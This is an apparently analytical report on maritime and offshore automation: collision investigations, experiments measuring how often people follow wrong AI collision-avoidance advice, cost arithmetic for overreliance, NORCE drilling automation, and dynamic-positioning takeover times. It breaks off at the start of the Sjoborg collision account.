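The bulk carrier *Polesie* and the cargo ship *Verity* collided in the German Bight at 04:55 on 24 October 2023. *Verity* sank quickly, and five of its seven crew died. According to MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026), visibility was good and both ships had room to manoeuvre. *Verity* had to keep clear under the COLREGs. Both watchkeepers accepted a passing distance that was too small, then acted too late and not decisively enough for others to notice. The local traffic service also intervened late.

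*Polesie*'s radar showed *Verity* as an AIS contact 36 minutes before the collision, although the officer had not yet set the radar to track it. MAIB's summary attributes the collision to the watchkeepers' decisions and does not mention reliance on automation. An AI assistant might have prompted them to act sooner, but officers who were willing to pass that close might have dismissed its warning or set its limit low enough that it gave none. Evidence about their reasoning is limited because *Verity*'s watchkeeper died and investigators could not fully question the key witnesses on *Polesie*.

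The container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the east coast of England on 10 March 2025, and one of *Solong*'s crew is missing and presumed dead. MAIB said in its interim findings that *Solong* was making 16 knots with its master alone on watch, and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout (The Maritime Executive, *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*). The tanker's operator replied that different watch requirements apply to a ship at anchor (Ship Technology, *MAIB preliminary report highlights conditions of North Sea collision*).

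These findings point to a missing lookout rather than a misleading system. Visibility varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. At 16 knots, a ship covers two miles in seven and a half minutes but a quarter of a mile in less than a minute. A lookout might therefore have seen the tanker in time in the clearer patches, but probably not in the thickest fog. There, the bridge would have needed radar or AIS to detect it early enough.

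The chief inspector refers to a completed preliminary assessment of the collision between *Scot Explorer* and *Happy Falcon* but doesn't say what either watchkeeper had relied on. The collision therefore can't be used as evidence for or against automation.

Advocates of AI lookout aids have used the same remarks to argue that such aids should be compulsory, as in Freight News' *Call for AI solution to prevent vessel collisions*. Their case is reasonable in light of the *Solong* collision, since a watchkeeper who is alone, tired or distracted could benefit from software that keeps tracking an anchored tanker in fog. But an ordinary radar can already sound an alarm when another vessel will pass too close. If crews switch that alarm off or ignore it, a new AI alert will help only if it is accurate enough for them to leave it on. The poor monitoring that the chief inspector observed is therefore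 a reason to automate more of the lookout, but the reluctance to use alerts is a reason to doubt that another alert will be enough.

### Why accident reports give no rate of overreliance

Accident reports alone cannot establish how often officers accept a wrong output, because they cover only the few cases that ended badly. They leave out crews who noticed the error and crews who missed it but came to no harm. Suppose GPS positions are wrong without warning on 1,000 voyages. If officers miss the error on 100 of these and 5 percent of those ships run aground, there will be five groundings to investigate. There will also be five if officers miss the error on 500 voyages and 1 percent of those ships run aground. The reports could look the same in both cases, although officers miss 10 percent of the errors in the first and 50 percent in the second.

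Accident reports also leave out the voyages on which automation helped. If an officer sees on the ECDIS that the ship is drifting towards a sandbank in fog and turns away, there is no accident to investigate. The *Royal Majesty* had sailed for three years with a navigation system that worked well, and the NTSB mentions those years mainly to explain why the officers trusted the system. Accident reports therefore can't show whether automation has prevented more groundings than it has contributed to.

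MAIB recorded 1,521 marine occurrences in 2025, against 1,510 in 2024 and 1,586 in 2023, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*. These national counts of accidents and incidents don't show what the crew was relying on, and they can't be converted to rates without the number of voyages or hours at sea.

The same limits will apply to accidents involving AI, and investigators will also need to know what the AI advised before they can establish that an officer followed bad advice. *Polesie* carried a voyage data recorder, so MAIB could see what had been on its radar and ECDIS screens. *Verity* was too small to need one, and investigators could recover no data from it. MAIB wants the requirement extended. If no recording includes an AI assistant's recommendations, investigators may miss its part in an accident, especially when the officer who followed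 them has died. The absence of AI from the accidents described here is therefore weak evidence that it has caused none. To measure how often officers accept wrong advice, researchers have to give it to them deliberately, in a simulator or a laboratory.

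## What experiments show about following wrong advice

The experiments closest to work on a ship's bridge give little direct evidence of how often trained navigators follow wrong advice. Those that counted how often people followed wrong collision-avoidance advice tested psychology students, and those with trained navigators mostly measured how well they understood an aid or what they thought of it.

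### Students with a collision-avoidance aid

The longest series of tests comes from a group of American psychologists around Christopher Wickens and Benjamin Clegg, who built a simple ship-handling task with an aid called Caskade. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes the task in detail. A student watches two ships on a screen. After 16 seconds, the aid recommends turning left, turning right or not turning. The student then has eight seconds to choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, or to stay on course. The student can't change speed. Each choice receives a score based on the passing distance, the deviation from the original course and two rules taken from the COLREGs.

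In one experiment, 72 students each worked through 40 of these encounters, 32 of which called for a turn. The aid recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32, making its turn advice 87.5 percent accurate. The students knew that the aid was reliable but not perfect. They followed 72 percent of the correct turn advice and 68 percent of the wrong advice. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

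Overreliance still caused fewer of these novices' mistakes than rejecting good advice did. Assuming that everyone who rejected a recommended turn went the other way, the average student chose the right direction in about 21 of the 32 encounters. Of the 11 or so mistakes, about eight came from rejecting good advice and three from following bad advice. The students would have done better to follow every recommendation, which would have given them 28 correct choices.

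Much of the rejection was related to the rules the students had just learned. Under the COLREGs, a ship that has to keep clear usually turns right and passes behind the other. The students followed correct advice to turn right 82 percent of the time, but correct advice to turn left only 61 percent of the time. The preference for right turns was stronger in the group's earlier experiments, which Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. Pharmer and colleagues put the earlier figure for left turns at 48 percent, and they attribute the improvement to telling students beforehand that the aid took the rules into account. Students also followed wrong advice less often than before, 68 percent of the time compared with 85 percent.

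The explanation may well have helped, but the comparison is between separate experiments, and the researchers changed the aid's algorithm along with the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the change made the students' manoeuvres safer. They report larger passing distances in their discussion of the experiment but no improvement in their general discussion.

The 68 percent is hard to apply to a ship because the researchers did not ask students for their own choice before showing the advice. A student who would have turned the wrong way anyway therefore counts as having followed the aid, and this must have happened often because the choice was mostly between left and right. Measuring the true overreliance rate requires recording people's own assessment before they see the advice, as in the bridge drills that instructors propose.

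The wrong advice was also not very dangerous. In the first experiment, the average passing distance was about the same whether the aid was right or wrong. In a later one, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it. This may be because advice counted as wrong if it had the worse total score for safety, efficiency and following the rules, even when the passing distance was ample. The studies therefore provide some evidence about whether people detect an inferior recommendation, but little about whether they would follow one into a collision.

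### Whether a confidence rating helped

Showing the aid's confidence in its advice is an obvious way to help people tell good advice from bad. The group tested this with 56 other students in *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022), and the 2025 paper analyses the experiment further. This time the aid was wrong in eight of the 32 turn encounters, and half of the students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation.

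The rating had no detectable effect. Students who saw it followed 75 percent of the turn advice, and those who did not see it followed 72 percent. Students who saw the rating also followed more of the wrong advice, 61 percent compared with 51 percent, but this gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in their passing distances or their trust in the aid.

Taken together, the students followed wrong advice 57 percent of the time and correct advice 75 percent. This time the difference was statistically significant, so they were catching some of the mistakes. (A breakdown by direction in the same paper gives 46 and 54 percent for wrong advice, which suggests that the true rate may be closer to half.)

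The rating's design probably explains much of its failure. The researchers based the rating on the difficulty of each encounter, which was greater when turning left and turning right would lead to more similar passing distances. They also made the aid err more often in difficult encounters.

| Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
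| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 difficult | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The last column combines students with and without the rating. Its values fall as the advice gets worse. The rating had no measurable effect, so the students must have sensed the difficulty in some other way. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from the scores that the aid did badly on hard problems.

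The confidence rating ranged only from 65 to 80 percent, while actual accuracy ranged from 59 to 100 percent. It understated accuracy in easy encounters and overstated it in difficult ones. Because it never fell below 65 percent, it never gave an unsure student a reason to turn the other way. A rating that sometimes dropped to 30 percent might have worked better. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence rating can be useless, but only weak evidence that all such ratings are.

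The same students rated their trust in the aid after the session. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.45 in the first experiment and at 0.59 and 0.67 in the two halves of the second, so it accounted for only about 20 to 45 percent of the variation in compliance. Attitude surveys, such as the one by Jirak and colleagues, are therefore a poor substitute for counting people's decisions.

In a related experiment from the group, participants moved a ship to work out which of six others was hostile, while an aid highlighted the most likely one. Half also saw an explanation of why the aid had picked that ship. Patton, Wickens and colleagues report in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* that the aid made people faster and more accurate, but that the explanation had limited effects on all aspects of performance.

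### What students noticed while an autopilot steered

An officer who leaves the steering to an autopilot may lose some of the situation awareness needed to reject bad advice. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 16 students in Berlin, none of whom had a boating licence. Each student took a simulated coastal vessel through a Danish fjord twice, steering by joystick on one route and using an autopilot on the other. Half also had to deal with frequent signals and small extra tasks.

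The researchers froze the simulator three times on each route, hid the screen and asked six questions. Two were about what was nearby, two about what it meant (such as the depth of water under the keel), and two about what would happen next (such as the change of course at the next waypoint). Students scored lower when the autopilot steered, and also when they were busy with extra tasks. The two effects added up, so not having to steer did not make up for the extra tasks. Scores fell most on the questions about what would happen next.

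The autopilot also made students worse at reporting how many vessels were close by, even though the chart display showed them in bright red. A seventh question asked about buildings on the shore. Students noticed more of these when they weren't steering, so they were apparently still looking around, but at the scenery.

Müller-Plath and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot study and want a larger one with professionals. They also say their earlier work found no systematic differences between students and officers. That may not hold generally, because an experienced officer has habits of looking that a student with one training session can't have. The experiment tested automatic steering rather than advice, and an officer who only receives advice still has to make the turn. The results apply most directly to the long stretches when the autopilot is on and the officer waits for the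 assistant to find something.

### Navigators and deck cadets on simulated bridges

The closest thing to a realistic trial of a commercial aid is a simulator study, *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen Swedish navigators sailed on full-scale simulated bridges at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Seven were final-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and instructors. They used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a program by the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed. In groups of three, they sailed separate ships in the same traffic for about 25 minutes, handling some situations with the program and others without it.

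The navigators liked the program and used it mainly to confirm or challenge a plan they had already made. They valued a function that projected the traffic forward to show how a manoeuvre would turn out. They also called the program blunt. Its calculations held the other ships' course and speed constant, and it worked out what was best for the navigator's own ship without accounting for difficulties this might cause among the others.

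When the program's early suggestions contradicted a navigator's plan, the navigator tended to dismiss it for the rest of the exercise, and some called it dangerous. When the early suggestions agreed with the plan, the same navigators tolerated odd ones later. Neither reaction is well calibrated, because agreement in an easy situation is weak evidence of how the program will perform in a hard one. After ten obvious recommendations at the start of a watch, a navigator may be more tolerant of the eleventh than it deserves.

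Weber and colleagues compared the navigators' plans and tracks with the suggestions of a real product, which they tested in clear, calm conditions. They didn't plant errors in its advice, so their study can't show how often navigators follow wrong advice. The participants may also have been unusually receptive to the product, since 15 of the 19 said beforehand that they felt positive or very positive about technical decision support.

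Researchers in Norway deliberately included poor advice in a study of only seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023, *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*). They told each student to imagine being in charge of eight remotely supervised ships. When a ship asked for help, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds to judge a suggested route on the ECDIS. The autopilot would follow that route unless the student intervened. In four of the eight situations, the suggested route was worse than another manoeuvre but would not have caused a collision.

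Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the system's accuracy at 60 on average and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44, with individual comfort ratings from 16 to 75. Two of the seven said that none of the suggestions had misled them, although half had been inferior. The study shows that detection of the inferior suggestions was uneven, but Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed them.

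In one situation, the students read the display correctly but misunderstood the suggested manoeuvre. Two ships were approaching from the right, and the suggested route bent to the left. The students thought their ship would pass ahead of both, but the route passed behind the first ship and then turned left to leave more room for the second. The line on the chart showed positions but not timing, and the students could not tell what the route was meant to do. All seven asked for a way to run the situation forward in time, the function the Swedish navigators valued most.

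### Tests of transparency with navigators

The Norwegian researcher Koen van de Merwe has studied more systematically what such a system should display. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know in an encounter, then designed the displays in workshops with five others. The displays add layers of information about what the system has detected, how it interprets the situation and what it plans to do.

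In the main experiment, which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) report in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations shown at four levels of transparency. With more transparency, they understood the situation better and did not report a higher workload. An earlier review of 17 experiments in several industries, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), also found a generally favourable trend, though it varied with the task.

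This is the best evidence that trained navigators benefit from seeing a system's reasoning. But the navigators only had to interpret the display, which is easier than deciding whether to overrule the system while also running a bridge. A navigator may understand that the system plans to pass behind a tanker and still not notice that it has failed to account for a fishing boat.

A further test by Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, had more mixed results. Navigators preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every part of their awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Seeing what the system will do next may make it easier to catch a mistake, but it also makes it more comfortable to let the system carry on.

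### How people come to follow wrong advice

Experiments in other industries have gone further in giving wrong advice to trained professionals. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises one in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Some had an aid that told them where the ice was, and others had one that also told them what to do. With either aid, pilots made more correct decisions when it was right but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. Professional training did not protect these pilots, and they had better physical evidence against the advice than an officer usually gets from a radar screen.

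Manzey and colleagues also studied the mental processes that lead people to follow wrong advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. In earlier studies with this task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked at the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Only a minority of the participants who had checked everything they needed to followed the wrong diagnosis.

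Some people check the advice and still follow it when it is wrong. They may see information that contradicts the advice and discount it, as Skitka's account of commission errors allows for, or they may open the right reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A company that logs whether an officer opened the radar window before accepting a recommendation would count such a person as having checked.

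Participants who had seen the aid fail in training were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked, and one failure had a stronger effect than a run of good performance. This supports running drills in which the aid gives wrong advice. It also means that after a bad first week with a good product, users may rely on it too little for months.

### Why an explanation can expose a mistake or hide it

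An explanation helps when it gives the officer something to check against what is actually around the ship. In the bridge drill with a false speed, an assistant that displayed "other ship: 9 knots" beside its forecast would have given the cadet a number to check against radar. A list of the vessels the software took into account lets the officer see if one is missing. Three of Madsen's seven students asked for such a list, and four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied. If the system has treated a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, it will name the wrong rule, and the officer may notice this at once.

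Another approach is to explain a manoeuvre by comparing it with the alternatives, since an officer who questions a recommendation usually has another manoeuvre in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) applies these contrastive explanations to supervised ships. For example, an officer who would have slowed down wants to know why the system recommends turning instead. If the explanation is that slowing down would bring a ferry within half a mile, the officer can check it by looking at the ferry.

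Explanations fail in several ways. They take time to read, and 60 seconds is little time for three layers of information about four ships. They may also describe the system's calculation accurately when its input data are false, which makes a bad recommendation more convincing. And people may treat the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Harbarth, Bodemer and Schnaubert gave 90 people traffic-route problems with AI recommendations and found that those who saw the reasons behaved more complacently than those who didn't.

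An explanation that contradicts wrong advice may not stop people from following it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a hospital simulation in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the algorithm was most wrong, their decisions deteriorated by over 100 percent, even though the display included data that did not support its prediction. The simulation had too few licensed nurses to show whether a licence makes a difference.

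*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that people examined extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but that the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. Giving officers information without a recommendation may therefore make them more attentive without improving their decisions.

### When an aid with fewer total errors does more harm

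For a shipowner, the experiments raise the possibility that an aid could reduce the number of mistakes and still do more harm overall, if the mistakes that remain are the serious ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, an officer working alone decides correctly in 90 percent, and the aid is right in 95 percent. For now, the officer's unaided accuracy is assumed to be the same whether the aid is right or wrong. With the aid, the officer decides correctly in 99 percent of the cases where the aid is right, but in only 50 percent of those where it is wrong.

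| | Errors alone | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 950 cases where the aid is right | 950 × 0.10 = 95 | 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 |
| 50 cases where the aid is wrong | 50 × 0.10 = 5 | 50 × 0.50 = 25 |
| Total | 100 | 34.5 |

The total falls by almost two thirds, and a company that counted only errors would be delighted. But in the 50 cases where the aid fails, errors rise from 5 to 25. Let each of these cost *k* times as much as an error in the other 950. The aid does more harm than good if

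9.5 + 25*k* > 95 + 5*k*

which gives 20*k* > 85.5, or *k* > 4.275. If a mistake in the cases where the aid fails costs more than about 4.3 times as much as any other, the officer is better off without it.

In general, let *a* be the share of cases where the aid is right and *h* the officer's accuracy alone. Let *r* and *w* be the officer's accuracy with the aid, when it is right and when it is wrong. As long as *w* is lower than *h*, the break-even cost is

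*k* = *a*(*r* − *h*) ÷ [(1 − *a*)(*h* − *w*)]

The result depends heavily on *w*, which experiments with wrong advice are meant to measure. The next table varies only *w*. Its last two rows use the rates at which students rejected Caskade's wrong advice, 32 percent in the experiment with 72 students and 15 percent in the 2020 work. These rates are included only to show the range.

| Officer right when the aid is wrong | Total errors | Break-even cost |
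|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24.5 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 34.5 | 4.3 |
| 32% | 43.5 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 52 | 2.3 |

Even in the last row, the aid halves the number of errors. Whether that makes it worth using depends on what it gets wrong. It may fail to detect an unlit boat, and an officer who relied on it might then notice the boat too late to turn. That mistake could easily do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary change of course. Or the aid may fail where two manoeuvres are almost equally good, and then the wrong choice does almost no harm. Most of the mistakes planted in the Caskade tests and Madsen's seven-student study were of this milder kind.

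The assumption that an officer alone would do equally well in both groups is generous to the officer, because fog and crowded water are hard for people too. An aid does the most damage where it fails at something officers find easy. If the officer alone would be right in only 70 percent of the 50 cases where the aid fails, and still made 100 errors in all, 15 of those errors would fall in those cases. The aid would then add ten errors there instead of 20 and remove 75.5 elsewhere, so the break-even point would rise to about 7.6.

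### Designs that make the user pause

Several researchers want to raise *w* by making it harder to accept advice without thinking. *From Sea to System* (2025), a paper on explainable AI for ships, cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reporting that overreliance can be reduced by "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an answer. On a bridge, the display might prompt the officer to mark the most dangerous vessel before it shows its own ranking. This design builds in the order recommended by advocates of judging first.

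Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the general idea "epistemic friction" and discuss two tools for creating it. A reflection machine makes the user stop and reconsider, for instance with a question such as "What would happen if the other ship did not turn?" A defeater is evidence against the advice, such as a radar speed that differs from the one the system used. Their main concern is ethical. They think habitual deference interferes with operators' duty to use their own judgement in high-stakes decisions, even if the system has never misled them.

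Defeaters (evidence against the system's advice) look more promising for the bridge, because they give the officer a fact rather than an extra task. But the system can find such evidence only in the sources it compares. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared two positions that shared the same fault, so it had no contrary evidence to show, even though the ship's separate Loran-C receiver had the right position.

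A forced pause can also cause errors, and the same arithmetic can weigh these against the errors it prevents. Suppose it raises the officer's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent when the aid is wrong, but lowers it from 99 to 97 percent when the aid is right, because some officers talk themselves out of good advice or act late. Errors in the 950 cases where the aid is right rise from 9.5 to 28.5, and errors in the 50 where it is wrong fall from 25 to 15, so the total rises from 34.5 to 43.5. The pause is worth having only if an error made when the aid is wrong does more than 1.9 times as much harm as one made when it is right. That is probably true on the open sea with 20 minutes to act, but in a narrow channel the delay may cause the accident. If the question appeared at every encounter, officers would presumably learn to click it away, as they do with ECDIS alarms, so a designer would have to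 keep it for serious decisions that leave time for a pause.

### What a trial at sea would have to measure

None of the numbers in the example comes from a ship. Orca AI's study of 139 vessels can't supply them, because it counted close encounters rather than decisions. To fill them in, researchers would need to measure the following:

- **The aid's accuracy (*a*).** Experienced navigators would have to review recorded radar, video and tracks afterwards and decide which recommendations were right, without knowing what the officer did. They would also have to look for vessels that the aid never detected, which its own log can't contain.
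- **The officer's accuracy alone (*h*).** The aid would run with its display switched off for randomly chosen periods. Its hidden log would show which encounters it would have got wrong, so that researchers could see how officers handle exactly those cases unaided.
- **The officer's accuracy with the aid (*r* and *w*).** Researchers would compare the officer's action with the reviewers' verdict, separately for right and wrong advice. Where time allowed, they would also record the officer's first assessment, as in the training drills.
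- **The cost of each error (*k*).** The final passing distance, the time left when the officer acted and whether the other ship had to take avoiding action would all help to grade severity. Counting every error as one would hide the very effect that the trial is looking for.

The number *w* would take the longest to estimate. If the rate is near 50 percent, researchers need about 96 cases of wrong advice to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way with 95 percent confidence. Collecting that many cases takes about 1,900 encounters if the aid is wrong in 5 percent of them, and 9,600 if it is wrong in 1 percent. Researchers would need still more if a few officers accounted for most of the encounters.

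Researchers can't plant dangerous advice on a real ship, so part of the evidence has to come from simulators. Simulator studies need to include enough mistakes without putting people on their guard. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, and placed the mistakes in borderline cases so that they would look natural. That is a sensible compromise for measuring overreliance in a short session, but with mistakes that frequent, officers would start to look for them, as they would in training drills. A more realistic test would include a single serious mistake, such as an undetected boat, after a long run of sound advice. But this would yield only one usable answer per officer, so researchers would have to recruit about 100 licensed officers.

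## Whether an offshore operator can take over in time

A navigator who doubts a recommendation usually has some minutes to check it. Controlling the pressure in a well or holding a vessel beside an offshore installation can leave much less time. The computer may act by itself, so the operator has to take control after something has gone wrong. Whether the operator can do this in time depends on how quickly the failure turns into an accident and how early the operator learns of it.

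### How drilling automation controls well pressure

During drilling, pumps push fluid down through the drill pipe. The fluid leaves at the bit and carries crushed rock back up the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole. Its pressure has to stay between two limits. Below the pore pressure, oil, gas or water flows from the rock into the well. Above the fracture pressure, the rock cracks and the drilling fluid escapes into it. In simplified form,

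pressure at the bottom = ρ*gh* + friction

where ρ is the fluid's density, *g* is gravity, *h* is the vertical depth and friction is the extra pressure needed to keep the fluid moving.

A hypothetical well is 3,000 metres deep and filled with fluid that has a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre. The fluid's weight produces a pressure of 441 bar at the bottom when the pumps are off, and friction raises it to 456 bar when they are running. Both pressures lie between the pore pressure of 435 bar and the fracture pressure of 465 bar. But if the fluid is 2 percent lighter than everyone thinks, the pressure falls to about 433 bar when the pumps stop, and oil or gas starts to enter the well.

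The driller sees mainly surface measurements, such as pump pressure, torque and the load on the hook that holds the pipe. Data from the bottom often arrive slowly, as pulses through the fluid. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), from the Norwegian research institute NORCE, describes a system that has to work from the same sparse evidence. It estimates what is happening in the well and chooses the actions that minimise

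expected time = time for the planned actions + Σ (probability of each incident × time lost to it)

This sum measures an incident only by the delay it causes, so the system needs separate protection against dangerous actions. NORCE provides some of that protection with operating limits that the software continuously recalculates. If the driller or the software commands a pump rate that could crack the rock, the system reduces it to the highest safe rate.

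The system also responds to faults. If crushed rock blocks the annulus and the pressure below the blockage starts to rise, the software immediately slows the pumps and lifts the bit so that it stops producing debris. It then monitors the pressure and either stops the pumps or finds a rate at which the fluid can still circulate safely. If the flow stabilises, it moves the pipe up and down to wear the blockage away. The driller is the fallback "pilot" and takes over only when automatic recovery fails.

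NORCE tested the system on a virtual rig and found that it drilled more cautiously as conditions deteriorated. The test did not measure how well a driller would take over from it. Less autonomous tools have had some encouraging results. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian drilling research programme, reports that companies have used a related system on more than 1,000 North Sea wells, and that 9 percent of these wells needed a technical sidetrack (a new hole drilled around a problem) instead of 30 percent. The people reporting this helped to develop the technology, and the figures may compare wells of different difficulty. Even so, a company that rejected such tools to keep its drillers in practice could be giving up a large benefit.

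### NORCE's two real-time scenarios

Rodica Mihai of NORCE and her co-authors use three "what if" scenarios in a later article on human oversight of AI-based drilling automation. Havtil summarises the scenarios, one of which concerns planning tools built on language models. They are hypothetical, so they can show how an accident might happen but not how often such accidents occur.

In the scenario on autonomous drilling, the system makes decisions in real time from uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of what it is doing to step in promptly. In the made-up well, a display reading "441 bar" looks safe against the lower limit of 435 bar, but if it showed the uncertainty, as "433 to 450 bar", the driller could see that stopping the pumps might let gas in.

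The other real-time scenario is about managed pressure drilling, in which the crew seals the top of the annulus and uses a choke, an adjustable valve, to add pressure from above. When the pumps stop, closing the choke a little can make up for the lost friction pressure. In the scenario, an AI system controls the pressure while an operator supervises. The operator may lose situation awareness if the basis for the AI's decisions is not visible enough.

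If gas enters the well, it makes the column of fluid lighter, so the software closes the choke further to keep the pressure at the bottom steady. An operator watching only that pressure sees nothing unusual. The signs are the change in choke position and more fluid coming out than going in. A vessel's thrusters can mask a rising wind in the same way, by compensating for it.

Mihai proposes giving each user the information that fits the job. In her view, drillers need to see the uncertainty and what the system is doing about it, while people in more supervisory roles need to understand the system's limits. She also wants to limit the amount of information. Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*, warn that even automated advisers, which leave decisions to the driller, can reduce the driller's situation awareness.

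### What a temporary safe state can do

NORCE's remedy for a bad handover is Safe Mode Management. One part of the software continuously monitors the well and tracks the operation in progress. When equipment or communication fails, or an attempted recovery does not work, another part chooses an action suited to that operation and puts the well into a temporary safe state. This gives the driller time to assess the situation before taking manual control. Mihai contrasts this with "shutting down abruptly or leaving everything up to the operator".

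The right action depends on the circumstances. If a data link fails during normal drilling, it may be enough to lift the bit and keep the fluid circulating gently. But if debris has blocked the annulus, continued pumping could crack the rock. No such state stays safe indefinitely. Fluid left standing turns to a gel, and restarting the pumps too quickly can then cause a pressure surge. Drilling too slowly leaves the bare rock unprotected for longer, and it may become unstable.

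A company can turn this into a test of its own design:

time the safe state lasts > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Johnsen and Park's range of two to ten minutes for an unexpected situation is a reasonable starting estimate of the time a driller needs to take over. The driller has a fair chance if the well stays stable for 20 minutes, but 90 seconds is below even the low end of that range, so the safe state would mostly delay the problem.

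Sometimes there is no safe state to enter. Gas may be flowing into the well at one depth while the rock at another is close to cracking, so raising the pressure could crack the rock and lowering it would let in more gas. The crew can then only limit the harm, for instance by closing the large valves that seal the well and moving people away. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* excludes both managed pressure drilling and well control, the work of stopping such an inflow, so its design for safe modes does not cover the situations where a safe mode is hardest to find.

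A floating rig can face both kinds of failure together. If its positioning system fails while it is connected to a well, it may have to seal the well and disconnect quickly, which is itself risky and expensive.

### How a vessel loses its position

Supply vessels often spend hours a few metres from an installation while a crane moves cargo. The dynamic positioning (DP) computer calculates how hard each thruster should push to hold the position and heading the operator has set. The operator sees the vessel's position relative to the target, the load on each thruster, the wind and a list of alarms. The system may also run a consequence analysis, which checks whether the vessel could still hold its position after the worst single failure.

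A vessel drifts off when it has too little thrust to resist the wind and waves. It drives off when its own thrusters push it the wrong way, for example because the computer is using a wrong position. A drift may take the vessel towards the installation or away from it, depending on the weather. A drive-off towards the installation can leave very little time for the operator to take over.

Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*, write that technology, rather than users' needs, has mainly determined how work is divided between operator and machine. They warn that the resulting increase in automation may reduce dynamic positioning (DP) operators' situation awareness, and rebuilding it after an alarm takes time.

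### How many seconds the operator has

Suppose a vessel is stationary 15 metres from a platform when a fault drives it towards the platform at a constant acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared. The alarm sounds once the vessel has moved 3 metres. When the operator applies full reverse thrust, the vessel slows at the same rate.

From rest, the distance covered in time *t* is ½*at*², so the alarm sounds after

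*t* = √(2 × 3 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 11.0 seconds.

If the operator acts at time *T*, the vessel has moved ½*aT*². Because it brakes as hard as it accelerated, it needs the same distance again to stop. The total is *aT*², which must not exceed 15 metres, so the latest safe moment is

*T* = √(15 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 17.3 seconds.

That leaves the operator about 6.4 seconds after the alarm to notice and understand it, take manual control and apply reverse thrust. In the next table, only the starting distance changes.

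| Starting distance | Latest moment to reverse | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 11.0 s | none |
| 10 m | 14.1 s | 3.2 s |
| 15 m | 17.3 s | 6.4 s |
| 30 m | 24.5 s | 13.5 s |
| 50 m | 31.6 s | 20.7 s |
| 100 m | 44.7 s | 33.8 s |

If the vessel starts 6 metres away, it has covered half that distance when the alarm sounds and needs the other half to stop, leaving the operator no time to react. To give the operator two minutes, the vessel would have to start about 860 metres away, which is outside the 500-metre safety zone around an installation and too far away to unload cargo. Setting the alarm to sound after 1 metre of movement instead of 3 would give the operator more time, leaving 11 seconds from a starting distance of 15 metres, but ordinary movement in the waves would set it off more often.

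The calculation overestimates the available time because it ignores the time real thrusters need to change direction. It also assumes that the thrusters work. If the vessel could brake only half as hard as it accelerated, the 6.4 seconds would shrink to 3.2, and if only a quarter as hard, no time would be left.

A late response is still worth making. If the operator acts 10 seconds after the alarm, the vessel hits the platform at 0.83 metres per second instead of the 1.22 it would reach with no action, which cuts the impact energy by more than half.

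### The Sjoborg collision in 2019

The supply vessel *Sjoborg* was unloading on the windward side of the Statfjord A platform on the night of 7 June 2019. Its dynamic positioning (DP) system was equipment class 2, which is meant to keep a vessel in position after any single failure of an active component. The Norwegian regulator Petroleumstilsynet, now called Havtil, reconstructed the collision in *Gransking av kollisjon mellom forsyningsfartøyet Sjoborg og Statfjord A* (2019).

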